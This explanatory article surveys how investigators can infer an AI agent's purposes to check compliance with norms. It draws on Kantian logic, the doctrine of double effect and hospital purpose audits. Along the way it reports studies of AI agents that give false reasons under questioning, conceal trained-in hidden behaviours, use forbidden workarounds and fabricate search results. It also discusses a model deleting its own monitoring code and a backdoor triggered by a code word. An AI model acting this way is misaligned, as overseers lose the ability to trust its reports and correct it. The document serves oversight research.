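# Inferring an AI system's purposes and circumstances from its actions to check compliance with norms

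## What has to be inferred, and what a check does with it

Many norms permit or forbid an act depending on its purpose or circumstances. A nurse, for example, may open a patient's file to treat the patient but not out of curiosity. Such norms also cover AI systems that act with little supervision, but they are hard to apply there because a list of a system's actions leaves out why it took them. Researchers in computer security, formal ethics and AI safety have tried to infer those reasons from the system's behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal computations.

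A *compliance check* is a procedure that determines whether a system kept a norm from a description of what the system did and, where needed, why. Criminal courts do something similar whenever an offence has a mental element. The United States Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011) makes it a crime to destroy a record knowingly and with the intent to impede a federal investigation. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, therefore requires the government to prove both the knowing destruction and the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Someone who knowingly shreds the same papers to clear a shelf has not committed this crime.

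### The deleted audit log

A language model is a neural network that reads text and writes a continuation of it. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Many agents also write out reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before or between their actions. The *transcript* records the instructions, written reasoning, actions and results of one whole run.

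Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest files and deletes one of them, the only copy of the audit log, which records who did what on the server. The delete command would look the same whether the agent wanted the space, wanted the record gone, or mistook the file for a spare copy.

To tell these apart, a check needs a description with more parts than the act. Moral philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use the *maxim*, a principle of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* puts in the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E". Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, writes it as a triple (C, A, G), in circumstances C do act A for purpose G, so that a computer can test whether everyone could act on it. Three maxims fit the deletion:

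- **Space.** C: the disk is nearly full and the largest file is the only copy of the audit log. A: delete the file. G: free disk space.
- **Concealment.** C: the only copy of the audit log shows something the agent did earlier. A: delete the file. G: keep anyone from reading the record.
- **Spare copy.** C: the disk is nearly full and the largest file duplicates a log that the server keeps elsewhere. A: delete the file. G: free disk space.

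The C in a maxim stands for the circumstances as the agent believes them to be. In the spare-copy maxim, these differ from the actual circumstances because there was no other copy. The results for three rules that an operator might plausibly write are as follows.

| Maxim | "Never delete an audit log" | "Delete records only for maintenance" | "Never knowingly destroy the only copy of a record" |
|---|---|---|---|
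| Space | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Concealment | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Spare copy | Breach | Does not apply, as the agent saw things | No breach |

Only the rule against deleting audit logs can be checked from the command alone. The maintenance rule is a *purpose restriction*, which allows something only for a named purpose. It allows the space maxim and forbids the concealment maxim. For the spare copy, its wording doesn't settle whether to apply it to the circumstances the agent believed it was in or to the actual ones. The agent thought it was deleting a duplicate rather than a record, so the rule doesn't apply to the circumstances it believed it was in. In the actual circumstances, it deleted a record for maintenance, which the rule allows. There is no breach either way, yet the operator has lost the log, which suggests that the operator also wanted the rule about sole copies.

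Criminal law has long needed rules for which circumstances count. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template many American states have drawn on, a person acts knowingly with respect to a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. According to *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental state that the offence requires. A human clerk who deleted the log believing it was a spare copy would have that defence against a charge of knowingly destroying the only copy. The defence depends on the mistake being genuine, which is often disputed with AI agents. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that one model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet.

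Even when the circumstances are settled, the results of an act still divide into intended outcomes and side effects. An *intended outcome* is one the system chose the act to bring about, and a side effect is one it only foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and only foresees the deaths. The *Model Penal Code* draws a similar line. People cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their conscious object, and *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. An agent acting on the space maxim destroys the record knowingly, and one acting on the concealment maxim destroys it purposely.

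The distinction between means and side effects is less clear than the bomber example suggests. The encyclopedia describes a "problem of closeness", in which some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to call them side effects. For example, freeing the bytes that hold a log is the same act as erasing the log. One way to identify the agent's aim is to ask what would have satisfied it. If the space had been freed but a copy of the log had survived elsewhere, an agent that wanted space would have lost nothing, while one that wanted to conceal the record would have failed. Formal work on intention turns such questions into a causal test.

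### Purposes without a theory of machine minds

The terms "wanted" and "took the file for" still need explaining when they are applied to a computer program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers an account that does not depend on whether machines have minds. It distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first uses its physical make-up. The second uses its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. The third, the *intentional stance*, treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett also applies it to chess computers and, more modestly, to thermostats.

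Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and the *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts such a thing as an intentional system "whatever its innards". A compliance check can rely on a weaker claim. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as holding that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. Here, a *purpose* means the end that best explains and predicts what the system does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study why models misbehave, similarly defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts.

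Dennett argues that, by default, we should assume a system believes the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it, and that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. "I didn't know the gun was loaded" is a poor excuse from someone who watched it being loaded. Anyone who claims that the agent thought the file was a spare copy therefore has to explain how it came to think so. The file might have been in a folder named "backup", or a note on the server might have described a nightly copy that had stopped running. The explanation fails if the agent had listed the backup folder a minute earlier and found it empty. Dennett also argues that language forces speakers to state their beliefs and desires more precisely than they hold them. An agent that gives one crisp reason when asked "why did you delete it?" may therefore be making its behaviour sound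 more clearly motivated than it was.

There is also a real chance that no attribution fits well. The post on warning shots raises the possibility that a model is "split-brained", with one internal process driving an act while another represents disapproval of it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that what drives language models have, if any, is an active and contested question. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-sounding failures such as deception overinterpret what models do, partly because the concepts are vague and the causal tests are limited. The working sense of purpose allows for this. If no purpose predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations, a check that needs a purpose should return no verdict.

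### Five kinds of evidence

An investigator may have the agent's actions, written reasoning, answers to questions, activations, and behaviour under edited conditions. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can establish.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats actions that contradict what the agent has asserted as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. An agent provides such evidence if it finds the backup folder empty and then writes that it is removing a duplicate. Usually, though, several purposes could explain the same actions. The post on warning shots lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators later found benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but closer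 inspection showed that the model had taken the planted text for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. The researchers chose the ten cases to make a point, so the list can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour has a benign explanation, but it shows that the benign explanation may be one that nobody thought of at first.

Written reasoning is useful here. *Model Incrimination*, a study of six environments in which models behave worryingly, uses the chain of thought to generate hypotheses and then tests them by other means, because written reasoning does not always reflect what drove the act. A line such as "this log is mirrored nightly" would suggest the spare-copy maxim but would not establish that the model acted on it.

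An agent's answers to questions are weaker evidence, at least when the agent has something to protect. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents assign work in a simulated company on behalf of employees, two of whom privately refused to work with a colleague. Other agents pressed for reasons. Of 135 agents that pursued the private preference, 107 made false claims about skills or logistics or cited a true consideration as if it were their actual reason. These agents were under pressure to explain themselves and had instructions to keep private matters private, so the figure does not estimate how often agents mislead in general. Training can also produce models that conceal their behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, that do not confess when asked directly.

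*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing a text. Researchers can search them for a pattern that correlates with a belief, such as that a file is a duplicate, without relying on what the model writes. They must still show that the pattern contributed to the deletion and did not merely accompany it.

Evidence of behaviour under edited conditions comes from *resampling*, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often with one detail changed. This is useful in the log case because the three maxims imply different responses to the same edit. If a worthless file of the same size is added, an agent trying to free space has no reason to choose the log over that file, while an agent trying to conceal something still does. If the log is labelled "only copy", an agent acting on the spare-copy maxim should leave it alone. Removing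 the entries about the agent's own earlier acts also removes the motive for concealment.

Aditya and Gerson made edits of this sort to a scenario in which the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding email. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs the model disclosed this or raised concerns in the email to investors. When explaining its actions, the model endorsed many motives. Removing the ethically charged material cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit. The rate came near zero (about 3%) only when the researchers removed several factors together. Ethics was therefore the main motive but not the only one, even though it was not the motive the model cited most often. Aditya and Gerson caution that in any such experiment it is hard to know exactly what an edit has changed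 from the model's point of view.

No one can look up the true answer afterwards, so *Model Incrimination* relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion, and even then one part of the answer may be more certain than another. When the older Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix a long list of coding errors before saving its work, it used a forbidden workaround in 13% of runs. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers shortened the list, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. It is less clear whether the model knew that the user would object. It did not take the chances the researchers gave it to hide what it had done, but they conceded that it might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

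### Three questions, and the price of a wrong answer

Any such case raises three separate questions: what information the check requires, whether the evidence can supply it, and how much harm an error in either direction would do.

Some norms can be checked without inferring the agent's purpose. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model judges reports against other agents. It receives the norms, the reported agent's recent actions and the reporter's complaint, and is told to "focus solely on the actions and norms provided". It returns 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if uncertain. This is enough information to check "never delete an audit log", but for "delete records only for maintenance" the model would have to guess why the agent deleted the records or answer 0.5.

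*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that designers should avoid requiring particular purposes of an agent wherever they can. According to the paper, nobody can certify that a model complies for the right reasons, and training that rewards the appearance of compliance makes models better at appearing to comply. It recommends building the reasons into the architecture around the agent, where people can inspect and contest them. This is good advice for the log, because the three maxims no longer matter if the file is stored where the agent cannot delete it. But the paper acknowledges that some norms still need case-by-case interpretation. Purpose restrictions on the use of data seem to be among them, since the same access serves both permitted and forbidden purposes, and access controls cannot distinguish the two. Checking one past act also requires less than certifying all future conduct.

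Mistaking subversion for confusion is more dangerous than the opposite error. The post on warning shots discusses a case similar to the log case, in which a model deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will get round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures. A developer who wrongly assumes confusion therefore leaves a hostile model with too little to restrain it. Wrongly assuming subversion wastes money and makes the model less useful. It also adds to a history of sensational claims about AI behaviour, which makes a later true claim harder to believe.

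The reviewer may also be biased. The encyclopedia's entry on double effect reports research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. A human reviewer upset by the loss of the log may therefore see concealment too readily. A model acting as reviewer may do the reverse. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that people explaining an employee's conduct named a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, while the model Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93%. These results come from one small model and one story about a human, but if the pattern carries over to judging AI agents, an automated reviewer would tend to miss concealment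 unless the transcript contained a motive for it.

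## Formal checks of maxims drawn from Kant's ethics

Kant's universal-law test says to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will everyone to act on. The test applies to the whole maxim, including its purpose, so two agents that issue the same command can get different verdicts. Several researchers have written this rule in formal logic so that a computer can apply it.

### The lying promise

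Kant's standard example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without meaning to. The first step is to state the maxim: when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get easy cash. The second step is to suppose that everyone in those circumstances does the same. Lenders learn that such promises are worthless and stop lending. The last step is to check whether the maxim contradicts that world. It does, because the borrower counts on a false promise to bring in money while willing a world in which false promises bring in nothing. Acting on the maxim is therefore forbidden, whether or not the borrower would enjoy living in such a world.

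Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction to look for. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act becomes impossible once everyone does it, as making a false promise would. This reading has trouble with violence. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, yet the maxim is plainly wrong. Christine Korsgaard defends a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. The mother's maxim fails this test because she needs to be alive to sleep, and in a world where mothers kill noisy infants she might not have survived her own infancy.

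The practical reading requires a purpose because it tests whether the act would fail to achieve that purpose if everyone acted on the maxim. The concealment maxim from the audit-log case fails in much the same way as the lying promise. If every agent with something to hide deleted its logs, operators would store logs where agents could not reach them, and trying to delete them would no longer conceal anything.

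### Singh's theorem prover

Singh adopts the practical reading and implements it in Isabelle, a theorem prover, which is software that checks whether a statement follows from given axioms and can search for the proof itself. The axioms refer to *worlds*, meaning complete ways things might be. In the triple (C, A, G), the circumstances and the purpose are statements that are true or false at a world. The act is a phrase such as "falsely promises to repay a loan", which becomes true or false once someone fills in who does it. The definitions run as follows:

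- An agent wills the maxim if, at every world where C holds, the agent does A.
- The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective once everyone wills it.
- The maxim is well formed if the circumstances contain neither the act nor the purpose.

The axiom then prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. Singh added the requirement that the maxim be well-formed after discovering that the axiom led to inconsistency without it. This requirement is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which can't guide anyone.

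A user gives Isabelle a maxim, definitions of its terms, some background facts and a proposed verdict. Isabelle returns a proof and the facts the proof used. A companion program can return a countermodel, which is a small invented world where the assumptions hold but the verdict does not.

Singh's main demonstration compares lies with jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but a lie achieves its purpose only if someone believes it, while a joke doesn't need to be believed. Under the assumption that nobody believes a statement once everyone utters it falsely, universal lying defeats its own purpose and universal joking does not, so the verdicts differ only because the purposes do.

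The machine-checked version of this argument is less convincing, because the formula for well-formedness is much stronger than the English description. Singh writes it as

¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

and requires it to hold at every world, where s is the agent. In ordinary logic "not (if C then G)" is true only where C holds and G does not. Taken literally, then, a well-formed maxim is one whose purpose never comes about and whose act the agent never performs. Such an agent never wills the maxim. The statement "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is then true by default, and the axiom prohibits the maxim whatever it is about. The printed proof that lying is prohibited fits this diagnosis. Its steps cite the condition on form and the assumption that the circumstances hold, but never the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. A weaker condition, that C can hold without A or G,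 would match the English, but someone would have to redo the proofs with it.

The triple also cannot represent an agent's mistake about its circumstances. Singh describes a maxim as a principle that agents understand themselves to be acting on, but the formal C refers to the actual circumstances at a world. In the spare-copy case, the agent wrongly believes the log is a duplicate, so C is false and the agent satisfies "if C, do A" at that world whatever it does.

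### A logic of acts done for purposes

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which builds purposes into its moral operators. Most logics of obligation attach "permissible" or "impermissible" to an act. Olson's operators attach to an act done for a purpose. In the running example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan. The verdict is

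Imp(For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)))

or, in English, it is impermissible for Karli to make a false promise to Jan for the purpose of having money to travel.

To derive the contradiction, Olson first replaces the names with variables, which turns the maxim into a universal law: everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three facts about the world: at least one other person wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other party believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. It follows that in the universalised world somebody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises, and promising is no way to get travel money. But in willing her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise is a way to get the money, so she has willed a contradiction.

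The operators can distinguish acts that look alike. Karli may cut Jan with a knife to murder a rival for a job, or cut a willing Jan in a life-saving operation. Olson argues that the first maxim fails and the second passes, without a special exception for surgeons. The verdict still depends heavily on the background facts. The third fact about promises implies that one false promise anywhere would end all belief in promises, which is plainly untrue. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic needs expressions such as "few" and "most" to allow for them.

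Another difficulty arises if an auditor uses the logic to describe past actions. Under Olson's rules, doing A for G entails that the agent does A and that A causes G, and a cause always brings about its effect. An agent that acts for a purpose therefore always achieves it. This is harmless when the question is whether a plan could work in an imagined world, but real transcripts contain failed attempts. If an agent deletes the audit log to hide something, unaware that a backup survives, the logic implies that it did not delete the log for that purpose, because the purpose was not achieved.

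### Reasons as the first half of a rule

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, put the agent's reasons into the "if" part of a rule, with no separate place for the purpose. Their example is a shoplifter who steals a watch. Let C₁(a) mean that agent a would like an item on display in a shop, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A₁(a) that a steals it. The *action plan* is

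(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

The arrow means that a regards the two conditions as justifying the theft, not that they logically imply it. The plan passes only if a can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while a's own reasons still held. The shoplifter's plan fails because if everyone stole under these conditions, shops would install better security and the shoplifter could no longer expect to get away with it.

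The failure rests on a prediction about shops, and Kim and colleagues propose testing such predictions with evidence, for instance by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. They apply the same approach to an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, where the question is whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens. This is a sensible division of labour, since the ethical principle determines which question to investigate and evidence can then answer it.

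Kim and colleagues, however, say that reasons are considerations an agent consciously uses to justify a choice, not psychological causes or motivations. An investigator of the audit log is looking for something else, since an agent could justify deleting the log by the need for space when something else explains the deletion. For an autonomous vehicle, they take the agent to be the designer of the software. That works if engineers wrote the rules by hand, as Kim and colleagues recommend for ethically relevant decisions, because the reasons can then be read in the program. In a position paper for Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker describes a separate system that would test such rules offline. A language-model agent has no list of rules with reasons attached, so somebody would first have to reconstruct them.

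The philosopher Fritz McDonald raised a related objection in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022). He argued that the test requires a machine to judge what it is rational to believe, to imagine a world in which everyone follows the same plan, and to understand what an agent takes as a justification, and he doubted that machines could do any of this. The doubt about imagination is weaker now, since current language models readily describe how shops would respond to universal theft, and the offline arrangement lets people make the judgement anyway. But it is still hard to know what a particular agent took as its justification, and neither better imagination nor a human judge solves that problem.

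McDonald also thinks the test permits too much. A world in which everyone ignores people in need is conceivable, but Kant objected that nobody could rationally will it. Kim and colleagues' test misses this objection because it checks only whether the plan could work. Olson's logic covers the case by adding the premises that willing anything requires being alive and that staying alive requires help from others. McDonald's other example is a society that agrees to let its cars swerve into a group of pedestrians to save a larger group of passengers. Kim and colleagues have two further principles, maximising utility and respecting other agents' plans. McDonald argues that the car policy satisfies all three principles but is still wrong because it treats the pedestrians as mere means.

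### Who writes the maxim?

All these systems start from a maxim that a person has already written. Olson says so and takes the process of formulating the maxim as given. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem and gives the example of a military drone that might bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Someone has to decide whether to include the hospital in the maxim's circumstances before any test can begin.

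The level of detail in a maxim matters because almost any act can pass the test if its maxim is specific enough. Philosophers call this the *tailoring objection*. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. One reply is that a name is morally irrelevant, but Singh admits that this requires a definition of relevance and leaves that definition to future work. Olson avoids the objection by removing circumstances from the maxim altogether. This is a serious drawback for a compliance check, because the maxim then can't include circumstances such as a nearly full disk or the belief that a file is a duplicate.

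A better reply appeals to facts about the agent. Singh takes the three-part maxim from the philosopher Onora O'Neill and treats it as the principle on which agents understand themselves to act. Kim and colleagues require the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. Their shoplifter's plan therefore refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch, because the thief would have stolen any item he wanted. John Doe would presumably lie under any other name, so his name is dropped from the maxim, which then fails the test. This requirement rules out maxims tailored afterwards to excuse an act, but it doesn't help when the agent really acts on a narrow condition. If a neural network were trained to lie only when a rare code word appears, its most general set of conditions would include the code word, and "when the code word appears, lie to get money" might well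 pass.

Describing the act raises the same difficulty. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder and might be judged permissible. A poor description can also make a permissible act fail. Singh mentions critics who consider a maxim of marrying a man to share a life with him, where the only circumstance is being a man. They object that reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is loving the man, and the corrected maxim passes. Korsgaard similarly redescribes the act in the case of a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. A maxim of lying to murderers seems to fail, since murderers would stop believing the answers. But this murderer has to hide his intentions, so Korsgaard describes the act as lying to a liar, which Singh's system classifies as permissible.

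The same manoeuvre can be applied to the audit log. Suppose the agent deleted it only to free space. If the act is "delete the audit log", the maxim fails, because if everyone did this, operators would lock their logs away and trying to delete them would free no space. If the act is "delete the largest file I have permission to delete", the maxim passes, because everyone could do this and still free space. Both descriptions are true, and Olson reports that O'Neill and another Kantian, Barbara Herman, think choosing between them probably requires moral judgement. Olson accepts that the logic may therefore not remove the need for human moral intuition.

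### Letting the model write it

Sanwoolu (2025) argues that language models could do this work. She accepts that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense, because they lack free will and cannot give themselves moral laws, but she thinks they don't need to be. People use practical judgement to notice which facts matter morally, and she thinks the transformer, the neural-network design behind language models, does an equivalent job because it is sensitive to context. In a University of Kansas news item about her paper, *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she compares AI systems to children who imitate honest behaviour before they are fully formed moral agents.

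Sensitivity to context makes a model good at writing sensible maxims, but it would equally help the model write a respectable maxim for an act it chose on other grounds. Something similar happened in Aditya and Gerson's experiment, where the motive Kimi K2.5 cited most often was not the main one. Experiments with hints planted in test questions provide evidence about how common such gaps between stated and actual motives are.

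Singh's definition of willing gives half of a test for whether an agent acts on its stated maxim. Suppose the agent says its maxim is to delete the largest file when the disk is nearly full, in order to free space. It should then delete the largest file in repeated runs with a nearly full disk. If it skips larger files and deletes the log, it is acting on some other maxim. But the definition covers only the circumstances (C) and the act (A), not the purpose (G). If the log happens to be the largest file, an agent aiming at concealment would behave the same way. Testing G requires an edit that distinguishes freeing space from concealment, such as adding a worthless file the same size as the log.

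A developer could also have the model state its maxim before acting, run the universal-law test on that maxim, and permit only the act the maxim names. Ordinary software could then confirm that the disk was nearly full and that the agent deleted the file it had named. The only evidence of the agent's purpose would still be the model's own claim. If training rewarded the model for passing the test, it would favour maxims tailored to pass.

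### The doctrine of double effect as a program

Applying the doctrine of double effect requires knowing an agent's intentions, just as applying the universal-law test requires knowing its purpose. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translate the doctrine into a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends at a given time. An act complies if it is not otherwise forbidden, its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and the bad effects are not the means to the good ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also think that the agent should wish it did not have to act, but they leave this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

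They tried the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Diverting it onto a side track, where it kills one person, complies. Pushing someone in front of it to stop it does not comply, and breaks only the condition about means. In both simulations, the programmers wrote in an obligation to save the two people, from which the logic derives the intention to save them. So the programmers supplied the intention by hand, as with the maxims in the Kantian systems.

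Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a bad effect is a means by removing every statement about the objects involved in it and checking whether the good effect still occurs. This test fails in the audit log example, because removing all mention of the log leaves no file to delete and no space to free. The loss of the record therefore counts as a means to the extra space, even for an agent with no interest in the record. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. Other researchers define intention causally instead.

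Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's argument that a check needs the system's intentions, and not just its *utility function*, doesn't depend on that definition. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. They describe two self-driving cars with the same utility function and the same available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each car must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. The example is open to question, since a liking for killing dogs ought to show up in a car's utility function. Their other argument is stronger. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they think it is out of reach. Intention therefore depends on at least utility and the perceived chance of success,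 and they regard how the two combine as an open research question.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a system must make its intentions and prohibitions available before anyone can verify that it complies. This is easy for a classical planning program, which receives its purpose as an explicit input. It is harder for a language-model agent, because investigators can read its activations but nothing in them is labelled as an intention. They consider verification impossible for a complete black box, which takes in observations and returns actions. Such a system could state its intentions in words, they add, but investigators would then have to rely on it to report its internal states honestly.

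## Hospital records: auditing whether data was used for a permitted purpose

Hospital auditors have to infer the purpose of an act, which the formal systems of Kantian ethics take as given. They have a log of who opened or sent which patient record, and a rule about why staff may do so. For instance, the American health privacy law HIPAA lets hospital staff use medical information for treatment and billing but not for gossip.

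Earlier software for such rules assumed that somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose. One method assigns purposes to job roles and records, and opens a record when its purpose matches the role's. A physician's role matches any patient's file, so the method can't stop a physician from reading a neighbour's file out of curiosity. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) proposed what they describe as the first formal definition of when a sequence of actions is for a purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, their 2012 paper, refined the definition and compared it with how people use the word "purpose".

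They distinguish two kinds of purpose restriction. An *only-for* rule permits an action only for the listed purposes, as when Bank of America let employees access customer information only for business. A *not-for* rule bans one purpose, as when Yahoo said it did not use the content of stored emails for marketing.

The main example is a physician who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice with a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. He takes an X-ray of a patient and sends the medical record to his practice. He says he needed the test to reach a diagnosis, which would count as treatment, but he also profits from the referral.

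### Acting while planning for a purpose

Tschantz and colleagues hold that an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning for that purpose, even if the action doesn't achieve it. If the practice's test fails and nobody reaches a diagnosis, the physician may still have sent the record for treatment. This avoids a problem in Olson's logic, where an agent that acts for a purpose always achieves it.

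The action must also contribute to the plan: the purpose would be worse served if the physician dropped that action and kept the rest of the sequence the same. Suppose the X-ray already shows the fracture clearly. The physician could make the diagnosis without sending anything to the specialist, so the sending is *redundant* and isn't for treatment. But an action doesn't have to be necessary. If either an MRI scan or the specialist's test would settle the diagnosis, neither is necessary, yet whichever one the physician chooses is for diagnosis.

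To compute this, they use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of someone who chooses actions one after another when chance partly determines the results. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- a set of actions;
- a transition function t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function r, which gives a number for each action in each state;
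- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

A strategy names one action for each state, and the best strategy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a)(s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′.

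Here the reward measures how well an action serves one purpose. The auditor keeps the states, actions and probabilities fixed, and uses one reward function for treatment and another for profit. Someone planning only for treatment should follow a strategy that is optimal for the treatment reward.

An optimal strategy can still include pointless steps after the diagnosis, because only steps before it delay the reward and so reduce it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which gives no reward and ends the activity. They reject an optimal strategy if another optimal strategy does the same things but stops sooner.

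### Two logs

In their model of the hospital, a diagnosis is worth 12 for treatment and the other actions are worth 0. The X-ray settles the diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to his practice, whose test works with probability 0.8. They leave the discount factor open. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| State | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray is clear | Diagnose | 12 |
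| X-ray is clear | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| X-ray is unclear | Send the record, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Diagnosis is made | Send the record | 0 |

In the first log, the X-ray was clear, but the physician sent the record before making the diagnosis. Sending was worth 10.8, while diagnosing at once was worth 12. Nobody planning optimally for treatment alone would have sent the record, so the log is proof that the physician broke the rule "share records only for treatment".

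In the second log, the X-ray was unclear, and the physician sent the record and then made the diagnosis. Sending was the best action available for treatment, so the log is consistent with that purpose. But if each referral also earns him 9 and a diagnosis earns him nothing, sending is also the best action for profit, and he can plausibly deny that he did it for the money.

Tschantz and colleagues are wrong to say that the same strategy is optimal for both purposes. On their own numbers, a physician seeking profit would send the clear X-rays too. The example still works for a single log, in which sending the X-ray fits either purpose. Over many patients, an auditor who knew which X-rays had been clear could tell the two purposes apart.

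### What the audit can conclude

The audit algorithm makes these comparisons automatically. It first checks that the log is possible in the model, which includes checking that the physician did the same thing whenever he was in the same state. It then computes the optimal values and goes through the log action by action. The log does not fit the purpose if some action had a lower value than the best one available, or if an action other than Stop had a value of zero or less. What follows depends on the rule:

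| Rule | Log does not fit purpose p | Log fits purpose p |
|---|---|---|
| Only for p | Breach | Inconclusive |
| Not for p | No breach | Inconclusive |

The "no breach" result is not always reliable. A physician who cared only about the fee would have no reason to make a diagnosis after sending the record, so the diagnosis is redundant for profit. Running the algorithm on the whole first log would therefore rule out profit as his purpose, even though the referral had no medical use. An auditor can avoid this error by testing the log only up to the sending, which is the act the rule governs. The log then fits profit but not treatment. Tschantz and colleagues recommend that auditors of not-for rules concentrate on cases like this, where a forbidden purpose explains the log and no permitted purpose does.

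An audit can never confirm that data was used only for a permitted purpose, because some other purpose might have led to the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance, but they think this matters little, since the physician is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is a fair answer about past conduct, but it is a weaker reason to trust an AI agent with new tasks, where a forbidden purpose might no longer lead to the same actions as the permitted one.

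Ulterior motives are hard to prove, which also gives hospitals a reason to adopt rules that don't mention purposes. A hospital can forbid physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. Such rules prevent some useful referrals, but an auditor can check compliance from the log.

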